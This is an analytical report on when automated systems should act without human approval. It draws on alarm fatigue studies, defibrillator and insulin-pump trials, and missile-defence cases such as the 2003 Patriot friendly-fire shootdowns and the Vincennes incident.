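The standard defines the onset of harm relative to the time staff need to respond. Harm is "immediate" if it can develop in less time than staff usually need to correct the problem by hand, and "prompt" if they usually have enough time. An immediate hazard therefore usually leaves staff no decision window. The standard's rationale, which Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2* reproduces, gives rough times of seconds to several minutes for immediate harm, several to many minutes for prompt harm, and many minutes to hours for delayed harm. Examples are a stopped heart (immediate), high or low blood pressure (prompt), and the failure of a pump that supplies routine fluids (delayed).

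A later amendment (IEC, 2020) describes how the person who hears an alarm should respond to each priority. A high-priority alarm should interrupt their current work, a medium-priority alarm should make them re-plan it, and a low-priority alarm calls only for awareness and perhaps action later. The priority is a suggestion, and staff decide how fast to respond based on their own assessment.

This ranking gives top priority to some alarms that staff will usually answer too late. The standard therefore adds that equipment that delivers treatment should, where practicable, have automatic mechanisms to prevent it from causing immediate death or irreversible injury. The rationale calls automatic protection "highly desirable, if not essential" where a hazard develops faster than people can respond.

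### Alarm loads and response times

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care over a month. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. They also checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types against the recorded signals and judged 89 per cent of them false. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* gives the share of true alarms for each type, from 3.3 per cent for one kind of slow heartbeat to 68.7 per cent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood.

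Other counts differ widely. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital and 771 in one of its intensive care units. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, of which only 15 per cent were false and 71 per cent were valid. Different definitions probably explain part of the disagreement. A valid alarm reports a real change in the patient, but the change may pass within seconds without treatment. In an older study of a children's unit, staff logged 2,176 alarms in a week, and only 5.5 per cent led to a change in therapy.

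IEC's amendment defines an alarm as "clinically actionable" if a panel of experts would agree that someone must act within the time its priority implies. A high-priority alarm about a real problem that can wait does not qualify, because its priority overstates the urgency.

Frequent alarms desensitise staff (alarm fatigue) and slow their response to important alarms. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* tested 16 nurses in a simulated 20-bed ward. Their median response time to important alarms was 8.1 minutes, and the slowest response took 63 minutes. When they wore a smartwatch that helped them sort alarms, the median fell to 3.3 minutes. The chance of surviving ventricular fibrillation is usually estimated to fall by 7 to 10 percentage points for each minute without a shock, so an eight-minute delay would eliminate most of the patient's chance of survival.

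Nurses may be less attentive to simulated patients than to real ones, but alarms are neglected on real wards too. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 237 deaths from neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004. Nurses interviewed for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, published in August 2026, said that when they are short of staff, they respond first to alarms from emergency patients. That is sensible, but it means that nurses respond to the same alarm more slowly on a busy day.

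### Delaying and filtering alarms

Many alarms end by themselves, so a monitor can avoid sounding some of them by waiting a few seconds. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit using delays and clinical context*, observed 1,214 alarms over 200 hours. They calculated that a 19-second delay would have removed two-thirds of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to nothing useful. They did not test the delay in a trial, so the result does not show what happens to patients whose alarms come later. A 19-second delay matters little when harm is many minutes away, but much more when the heart has stopped.

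Another option is to adjust the alarm limits to each patient, since a heart rate that is alarming in one person can be normal in another. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, studied software that prompts nurses to do this in a 56-bed unit. They note that nurses often leave the settings unchanged because of other demands and alarm fatigue, so those who deal with the most false alarms may have the least time to adjust the limits.

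Software can also combine data from several sources before it alerts anyone. *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care* (Colquhoun, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses running medians to smooth out brief errors in the readings, then pages or texts the staff member responsible. Over 17 months on a surgical ward, 88 per cent of the alerts from a simpler version were actionable. Patients there are more stable than those in intensive care, and Colquhoun and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, acknowledge that the system still needs testing on sicker patients.

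If a nurse does not answer within a set period, a networked alarm system can detect that nobody has taken responsibility and redirect alarms to a colleague. These systems pass authority from one person to another. They do not treat the patient, and they stay at the advisory end of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

### How an implanted defibrillator decides

Some patients need treatment sooner than staff can give it. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small device, usually placed under the skin of the chest, for people at risk of dangerously fast heart rhythms. It acts without human approval, following fixed rules and settings that a doctor chooses.

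An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) measures the time between heartbeats. When enough beats exceed a programmed rate for a programmed time, the device classifies the rhythm as a possible emergency. Many devices then check whether the rhythm started in the upper chambers of the heart, because such rhythms are rarely an immediate threat to life. If the rhythm seems to come from the lower chambers, the ICD usually tries pacing first. It sends a short burst of weak pulses, slightly faster than the heartbeat, which can interrupt the abnormal rhythm without pain. If pacing fails, or the heart is beating too fast for pacing to be worth trying, the device charges and delivers a shock.

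Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart, can deteriorate into fibrillation, but it can also stop by itself, and some patients remain conscious throughout. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026), a review of defibrillator evidence, cites a study in which pacing ended about three-quarters of fast ventricular tachycardias, at 188 to 250 beats a minute.

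Doctors once thought that an ICD had to react quickly and at fairly low heart rates to prevent sudden death, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. They therefore accepted more unnecessary shocks, which are painful and can themselves trigger a dangerous rhythm.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

MADIT-RIT, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, tested that belief. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the same kinds of device and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. All the patients were at risk of a dangerous rhythm but had not yet had one.

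| Programming | Patients | When treatment begins | Patients with inappropriate therapy | Patients with appropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | After 2.5 s at 170–199 beats a minute, after 1 s at 200 or more | 20% | 22% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | 500 | After 2.5 s at 200 or more, never below 200 | 4% | 9% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | 486 | After 60 s at 170–199, after 12 s at 200–249, after 2.5 s at 250 or more | 5% | 6% | 21 (4.3%) |

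"Therapy" here means pacing or a shock. It is inappropriate, or a false activation, if the patient had no dangerous ventricular rhythm. Both new settings reduced the risk of inappropriate therapy by more than three-quarters, and patients did not faint significantly more often.

Appropriate therapy, meaning treatment for a real ventricular arrhythmia, was also less common under delayed settings. It was given to 22 per cent of patients under conventional settings and 6 per cent under delayed settings. Because patients were randomly assigned, about as many in each of the three groups should have had real arrhythmias. Roughly three-quarters of the patients whom a conventional device treated for one would therefore apparently have needed no treatment if the device had waited. These treatments resemble nuisance activations, because the hazard was real but would have passed without the machine.

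High-rate programming also reduced the risk of death by 55 per cent compared with conventional programming, or about one fewer death for every 29 patients over the trial. The 44 per cent reduction in the delayed group was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it.

The result on deaths is less secure than the result on false activations, because it rests on 50 deaths in the two groups and deaths were not the trial's main outcome. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the findings hypothesis-generating and raises the possibility that pacing itself does harm. If so, even the gentle first step would be riskier than doctors had assumed. Most of the unnecessary treatments in the trial were pacing, not shocks. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, by Ruwald,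 Schuger and colleagues, later examined the deaths because nobody had fully explained the reduction. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, funded the trial.

Other research supports the finding that ICDs used to act too soon. The ADVANCE III trial compared ICDs set to begin treatment when 18 of the last 24 intervals between beats were short with ICDs set to wait for 30 of the last 40. At 200 beats a minute, the longer setting delays the earliest possible detection from 5.4 s to 9 s. De Sensi and colleagues report that this change reduced treatments by 37 per cent. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, patients with the longer setting also had fewer inappropriate shocks and did not faint more often. Deaths did not fall significantly in ADVANCE III, so the trial supports the safety of waiting longer but does not confirm that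 it saves lives.

In an editorial on MADIT-RIT, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors, as a general rule, to wait for certainty before treating, even though the device will then miss some important arrhythmias (Stuart, *AHA*).

### How far the result carries

The trial shows that doctors had set the devices to take over too early, but not that a device can safely act after the last moment when treatment would work. Even in the delayed group, the devices waited only 2.5 s at 250 beats a minute or more, where fibrillation is most likely. They waited a full minute only at the slower rates that a patient can often tolerate.

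Waiting helped because many arrhythmias stopped in the meantime and the treatment could do harm. If three in four arrhythmias stop during the wait, the device avoids three unnecessary treatments for each necessary one it delays. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the delay does less than three times the harm of an unnecessary treatment.

A train differs in both respects. Its stopping point rarely moves and a needless stop does little damage, so there is little benefit in ETCS delaying the brakes. A fighter in a dive is closer to the ICD case because the pilot will usually pull up without help, but waiting too long to intervene in a dive is fatal. The case for waiting applies in part to cars, since some hazards disappear and needless braking can do harm.

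MADIT-RIT's method matters beyond cardiology because only a randomised comparison of thresholds showed that experts' plausible argument for fast treatment was wrong. Other fields rarely have such evidence, partly because their emergencies are too rare.

### A veto window that tests consciousness

A wearable defibrillator protects people who may need an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) only for a while or cannot have one yet. It is a vest with electrodes that monitor the heart and can deliver a shock. Unlike an ICD, it cannot try pacing the heart before it delivers a shock, but it can give the patient a chance to respond first.

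*False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* describes typical settings for the LifeVest, the most widely studied model. The patient has 60 s to respond if the heart rate passes 150 to 160 beats a minute in what looks like ventricular tachycardia, and 25 s if it passes 200 to 210, which the device treats as fibrillation. The vest vibrates, then sounds a loud siren, and a recorded voice warns bystanders of the shock. A conscious patient can press a response button to hold off the shock. According to *Sudden cardiac death while waiting*, the vest shocks a patient who has lost consciousness and does not respond, up to five times in one episode.

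This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the veto is unusual because it tests whether the patient is conscious. Pressing the button shows that the heart is still pumping enough blood to keep the brain working, which the electrical signal can only suggest. The patient does not need to know whether the device has read the heart rhythm correctly. A patient who does not press the button has probably fainted, whereas a trained operator at a console who does not respond may only be busy.

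*Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* reports results from the European registry WEARIT-II, which followed 781 patients. Ten patients received 13 appropriate shocks, each of which ended the dangerous rhythm. Two patients received an inappropriate shock. Another 22 patients pressed the button in 47 episodes, 23 of which involved a fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers. If all 23 had led to shocks, there would have been 25 inappropriate shocks instead of 2.

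The other 24 episodes were sustained ventricular tachycardia, the rhythm the vest is meant to treat, in patients who were awake enough to stop the shock. De Sensi and colleagues take this as evidence that an appropriate shock does not always save a life, because some patients would have survived long enough for other treatment. They acknowledge that a registry cannot show what would have happened to the patients who received shocks if they had not been shocked.

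The test can fail because a confused patient may not press the button on the vest, and a patient who presses it may still be getting worse. *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* stresses that doctors must choose patients who understand the instructions and train them to respond. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes a phone app that would give people with implanted devices similar control, but only as a future concept. Modern programming has already reduced the share of patients who receive an inappropriate ICD shock within four years to about 7 per cent, so the app would add less than the vest's button does.

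The vest also works only if the patient wears it. In the randomised VEST trial, 48 of the 1,524 patients assigned a vest died, and only 12 of those 48 were wearing it when they died or during the event that led to their death. Appropriate shocks initially restored a normal rhythm in 20 patients in the trial, but six of them had died by day 90. Counting successful shocks therefore overstates the number of deaths prevented, because a patient whose heart is failing may die of something a shock cannot treat.

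### Insulin pumps that stop in advance

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but too much of it lowers their blood glucose until they become confused or unconscious. The danger is greatest at night, when they may sleep through an alarm. An early pump with a built-in glucose sensor, Medtronic's Paradigm Veo, stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours if glucose was low and the patient did not acknowledge the alarm. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* points out that such a pump reduces the severity of low glucose but does not prevent it. Insulin already in the body keeps working for hours after the pump stops.

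The action therefore needs so much time that the last effective moment comes long before the harm. Later pumps act on a forecast. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, Medtronic's MiniMed 640G usually suspends insulin when two conditions hold:

current glucose ≤ low limit + 3.9 mmol/L

predicted glucose in 30 minutes ≤ low limit + 1.1 mmol/L

If the patient sets the low limit at 3.4 mmol/L, the pump can stop insulin delivery once glucose is at or below 7.3 and the forecast is at or below 4.5. For example, if glucose is 6.6 and falling by 0.08 a minute, the forecast is 4.2 and the pump stops delivery, although the current reading is normal. If the patient does not intervene, delivery resumes within two hours.

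The machine's authority to stop insulin has a time limit because stopping is only temporarily safe. A short pause after a false alarm usually causes a mild rise in glucose, but a long one can lead to a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

Because the pump acts on a forecast, it acts earlier than some devices warn. Puhr, Derdzinski and colleagues (2019), in *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance*, describe a glucose monitor made by their employer, Dexcom. It alerts the user when it predicts a reading of 3.1 mmol/L or less within 20 minutes, and leaves the response to them. Pausing insulin is mild and works slowly, unlike emergency braking in a car, so the pump can reasonably act first.

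Randomised evidence supports these pumps. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reviews 11 studies of automatic suspension, ten randomised, with 1,130 participants in total. Manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave equipment or other help to three more. In SMILE, a six-month trial of the MiniMed 640G in 153 people at high risk, the group with automatic suspension had 3 episodes of severe low glucose, compared with 18 in the group without it. *Predicting Factors Associated with Hypoglycemia Reduction with Automated Predictive Insulin Suspension* (Habteab, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020) later used the same trial to look for the patients who benefit most.

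### Learned models

The defibrillators and pumps described here follow rules that engineers wrote. Hospitals also use models trained on patient records to predict which patients will deteriorate, but generally only to advise staff. Since 2006, the alarm standard has required manufacturers that use neural networks or similar methods to include in the instructions an overview of how the system determines an alarm.

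The best recent evidence is a randomised trial of CONCERN, a system that scores hospital patients' risk of deterioration. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) compared units that could see the score with units that could not, over about 61,000 hospital stays. The model draws on how often nurses record observations and notes, since a worried nurse checks a patient more often. In the units with the score, the risk of death was 36 per cent lower and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25 per cent more common, possibly because staff recognised trouble earlier and moved patients sooner. CONCERN gives hours of warning, so a person has time to make every treatment decision.

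Training a model to recognize which alarms matter is harder because someone has to label the examples. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, published in 2025, counts an alarm as actionable if staff intervened within a certain time to counter the patient's deterioration. But overloaded staff sometimes miss alarms that needed a response. Unless the labels account for these misses, a model trained on them could suppress similar alarms.

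*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on past records to recommend when to add a second drug that raises blood pressure. The model recommended the drug for 87 per cent of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. Patients whose treatment happened to match the model's advice were less likely to die. That comparison is retrospective, and doctors may have had reasons that the records do not contain, so the model needs a trial before anyone relies on its advice, let alone lets it control the drug.

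Learned models have gone furthest towards acting alone in insulin delivery. In 2024, Kovatchev and colleagues let a neural network control the insulin pumps of 15 adults under supervision. The participants' glucose stayed in the target range 86 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent under a conventional controller. The researchers had trained the network to imitate that controller, so the result shows that a learned model can reproduce well-tested rules with less computing power.

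## Missile defence: choosing the engagement mode in advance

Like a doctor programming a defibrillator, the commander of a missile-defence unit has to settle most questions of authority in advance, because an attack may leave only seconds to respond. The commander does this by choosing an engagement mode, a setting that determines which steps towards firing need a person's approval. The choice is harder than the doctor's because friendly aircraft and airliners often share the sky with the missiles, and firing on one by mistake can kill everyone on board.

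### From detection to firing

A radar detects an object, and a computer joins successive detections into a track that gives the object's position, course and speed. The crew or the computer then classifies the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and works out whether it is friendly. Identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, helps with this. If the object seems hostile and threatens a defended area, the crew or the computer assigns a weapon to it, fires, and checks whether the weapon has destroyed it.

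The table shows how people and machines divide the work in the US Navy's Aegis, the US Army's land-based Patriot, and the close-in guns that form a warship's last layer of defence.

| System and mode | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, manual | Detects and tracks | Identify the target, choose a weapon and fire |
| Aegis, automatic with a human firing | Every step up to firing | Press the fire button |
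| Aegis, fully automatic | Every step, for targets that match preset rules | Set the rules beforehand and stop an engagement if necessary |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Detects, classifies and supports the decision | Authorise each engagement |
| Patriot, automatic | Every step | Halt an engagement, or abort the missile in flight |
| Close-in gun, automatic | Every step | Switch the gun on or off, or hold its fire |

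All of these modes follow fixed rules. Aegis crews can write rules in advance based on a target's speed, height, direction and IFF reply. They can therefore let the computer fire at fast, low objects from one direction but require approval for everything else.

Patriot offers less choice. In semi-automatic mode it will not fire without an operator's approval, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 6. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, calls the automatic mode mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of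 space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly and misidentification is much more likely.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes an operator who switches Patriot to automatic to engage a ballistic missile as trading control to the computer. A person makes this decision, but it covers every target the computer accepts until someone switches back.

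Close-in guns leave the least for people to decide once the guns are switched on. The best known, Phalanx, is a radar-directed 20 mm gun effective within about 1.5 km. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used one against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 instead of the practice target the aircraft was towing. An officer had given permission to fire while the aircraft was still in range. Both crew members survived.

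### A missile at the horizon

The Earth's curvature hides a missile that flies just above the sea until it is quite close. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first see it is roughly:

radar horizon = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A ship's radar 15 m above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 m from about 25 km away. Many anti-ship missiles fly at around 250 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, and some fly at 750 m/s or more. Suppose the ship needs 8 s to establish a track and prepare a launcher, and its interceptors average 750 m/s and must meet the missile at least 3 km from the ship.

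The slower missile is 100 s from impact when it appears. It covers the last 3 km in 12 s, and an interceptor takes 4 s to reach the 3 km point, so the interceptor must launch at least 16 s before impact to be effective. This leaves a decision window of 100 − 8 − 16 = 76 s. The faster missile is 33 s from impact when it appears, which leaves 33 − 8 − 8 = 17 s.

A captain would prefer to leave time for a second shot in case the first misses. If the crew needs 3 s to see that the first shot has missed, the first interceptor must launch much earlier.

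| | Missile at 250 m/s | Missile at 750 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to impact at first detection | 100 s | 33 s |
| Decision window with one shot | 76 s | 17 s |
| Decision window that keeps a second shot | 67 s | 3 s |
| Missiles one person can approve in the one-shot window, at 5 s each | 15 | 3 |
| Time to impact at a close-in gun's range of 1.5 km | 6 s | 2 s |

These figures are for a ship on its own, and an aircraft overhead can see farther and lengthen the warning. But a captain who waits for the radar contact before considering a change of mode could use most of the 17 s on the order alone. The number of missiles matters as much as their speed, since an operator who can comfortably approve engaging one fast missile cannot do so for ten that arrive together. Hawley accepts automatic modes for this reason, because operators who insist on checking each engagement may be overwhelmed in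 a saturation attack, one with more missiles than a crew can handle.

The forecast behind a mode can be wrong, as the United States learned at some cost in 2003.

### Patriot in Iraq

The forces that invaded Iraq had up to 62 Patriot fire units, including 22 from allied countries. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and noted that operators had learned to trust the software. Such a design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

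Patriot did well against the missiles. The board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The missiles were slower than the fastest ones Patriot might face and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight. But the coalition wanted to intercept them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads, which made the task harder.

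Patriot was not assigned to shoot down aircraft, but it was allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On 23 March its computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as one of these missiles, and a Patriot battery shot the aircraft down, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units, two of which (18 per cent) destroyed friendly aircraft.

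That percentage depends heavily on how few missiles Iraq fired. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. At that rate, if each attack involved 500 missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties overhead, Patriot would shoot down one friendly aircraft in about every 20 attacks, or one for every 10,000 missiles engaged. The real rate would vary with how the aircraft behaved and how close they flew to Patriot batteries. Even so, software that looks excellent in the war its designers expected can be dangerous in a different war. To keep friendly losses in Iraq below one for every 100 missiles engaged, Patriot could have mistakenly shot down no more than about one sortie in 450,000.

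### What the crews knew

The board also found faults beyond the automatic mode. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared much less information than planners assumed. A Patriot battery could be almost alone on the battlefield, with only a weak link to its battalion headquarters.

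The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the battery had lacked its normal links with headquarters. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on types found around the world, not on those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew took part in the decision but had little independent information with which to correct the computer.

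Hawley traces the crews' trust to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Scuds made the Army confident in the automatic mode. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but operators' training did not cover this. The Army instead encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also reduced their training and put less experienced people in key positions. Hawley had warned of this kind of failure in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

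The Army's board of inquiry criticised training by rote drill and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley is more sympathetic to the crews, arguing that they did what the Army had taught them and that years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders had left them poorly equipped to do anything else.

### A safeguard that became a trigger

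After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but ordered units to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could then select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

The F/A-18 was shot down under this arrangement. Radio interference between radars produced a false track that the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, but the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 nearby.

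Standby put a person back in the loop in the sense that nothing could fire without a human order. But the ordinary order to ready the launchers also gave consent to fire. A captain could not save 10 s by preparing the launchers without also giving up the decision to fire.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer because it found there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and attributes the board's confidence to hindsight. Someone who believes a ballistic missile is incoming has strong reasons not to abort the interceptor, and only seconds to find out that the belief is wrong.

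The next control was too restrictive. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each engagement. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get such approval against a ballistic missile, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting.

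Engineers later gave Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe, which lets crews keep the launchers ready to fire but requires the operator's explicit consent to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army also began training crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017, Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the test script.

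### What the intercepts are worth

The two losses must be weighed against nine missiles that did no harm. Suppose requiring a person's approval had prevented both shootdowns but taken long enough to let one missile through. Requiring approval would have been better unless that missile did more harm than the two shootdowns combined. Most of Iraq's Scuds in 1991 killed nobody, but one hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The comparison therefore depends on what the missile would have hit, which a crew can only partly predict.

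Hawley considers Patriot's engagements with ballistic missiles too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step, so a crew cannot simply run the system in semi-automatic mode against them. The Defense Science Board wanted a protocol with more operator oversight and control of major actions, but it did not ask the Army to abandon automation. It also wanted better IFF, shared tracking information, and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

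Some of these measures, such as a corridor, are more valuable than a change of mode. If friendly aircraft return along a route that Patriot is set not to fire into, the computer and the crew both make fewer mistakes, and neither needs extra time. But an enemy who learns the route may use it too.

### When people keep the decision

Better oversight helps only if the overseer has a more accurate picture of events than the machine. In the third friendly-fire incident that the board examined, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an Iraqi missile site.

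The worst case came earlier, on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The Vincennes had Aegis, but people identified the target and decided to fire. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They radioed warnings, got no reply, and told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

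The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the data Aegis had recorded that the aircraft had been climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Fogarty also found that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. Once the crew expected an attack, they interpreted what they saw and heard to fit that expectation.

The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, nearly three times the longest decision window in the table. Lack of time therefore cannot explain the whole error, though the gunboat battle took up much of the crew's attention. It is unclear whether the fully automatic mode would have done better, because that would have depended on the rules the crew had set. A crew expecting fighters might have set rules that an airliner could meet.

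People can also fail by not firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft launched two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but did not fire, and the ship's Phalanx was on standby. Fogarty's report mentions the attack as one of the influences on the Vincennes crew a year later. A captain who remembers a ship hit because its crew hesitated is likely to hesitate less, even when the evidence is weak.

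More recent equipment has not removed the problem. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, also an Aegis ship, shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18, which escaped. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. The captain had lost track of the situation, and the team in the ship's combat centre could not help. Investigators also blamed too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group.

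Earlier that year, confusion between friend and enemy had led to the opposite error. On 28 January 2024 an attack drone struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. According to *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026), the drone arrived as a friendly one was returning, and the base fired no interceptor. The paper also describes a different failure at Langley air base in Virginia in December 2023, when the base detected drones on 17 consecutive nights but could not establish what they were for, and nobody there had the authority to act.

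These few cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes. But in the Tornado, F/A-18, Vincennes and Gettysburg cases, a wrong identification came first, and the engagement mode affected only whether someone had a chance to correct it. Keeping a person in the loop is most valuable when that person has a separate source of information, such as a flight schedule or a radio link to the aircraft, and enough time to consult it.

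### The American rule for automatic defence

US policy on autonomous weapons, set out in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats defence against sudden attack as a special case. As War on the Rocks points out, the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, contrary to a common belief. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

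Paragraph 1.2.d(2) exempts some defensive weapons from this senior review. The exemption covers "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems used to select and engage materiel targets". They must be used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on an installation with personnel or a platform, such as a ship, with people on board. A weapon counts as operator-supervised if its design lets operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

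Aegis in its fully automatic mode and Patriot in its automatic mode fit this description. But the directive sets no minimum time for a veto, so a design can give the operator the stop button that the definition requires and only 3 s to use it. American air defences have worked for about 20 years under a similar demand for "positive human control". Hawley complains that nobody has clearly defined the term, and says that developers and users have treated the demand as met even when it means little more than having somebody at the console.

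The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's exemption let supervised weapons select any targets except humans when defending manned installations and platforms. The 2023 version limits the exemption to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, but extends it to networked defence, in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the installation it protects. A separate new exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

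In 2026 *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive again and required a review every year, because AI is developing so quickly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The memorandum did not change the clause on time-critical attacks. The wording quoted above dates from January 2023, and an update could replace it.

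### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is an American programme to defend the whole country against missiles, partly with interceptors in orbit. Its manager, General Michael Guetlein, described its command system at a conference on 14 September 2026. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote him as saying that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and then shift "more and more toward more and more automation" as the threat accelerates.

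Aegis and Patriot already let commanders change modes as the danger grows. Golden Dome would do the same on a much larger scale, and a single change might affect many weapons at once. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in its command system, so learned models may do some of the work that fixed rules do in Patriot.

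The case for the plan begins with the time available. An interceptor in orbit can hit a missile during its boost phase, but only while the engine is burning and only if its orbit brings it within reach. As a rough illustration, suppose the engine burns for 180 s, satellites take 45 s to detect the launch and establish the missile's course, and the interceptor needs 100 s to get there. The decision window is then 35 s. Suppose also that 20 teams work in parallel and each needs 10 s to approve an interception. Together they can approve about 70:

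largest number people can approve = teams × decision window / time per approval

In an attack with 300 launches, 230 would go without an approved interception. Someone would also have to assign interceptors, avoid sending several after the same missile, and decide which to leave for defences farther along the route. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, agree that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in the time available.

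There are also good reasons to require human approval in peacetime, as the plan does. When large attacks are very unlikely, an apparent missile launch is more likely to be something else, such as a space launch or debris. A false activation could also be far more serious than the loss of an aircraft, because another nuclear power might treat it as hostile. Requiring approval helps protect against that error, at some risk of a late response. A fixed automatic mode would repeat the Patriot problem on a larger scale, because nearly all the events the system monitored would be harmless.

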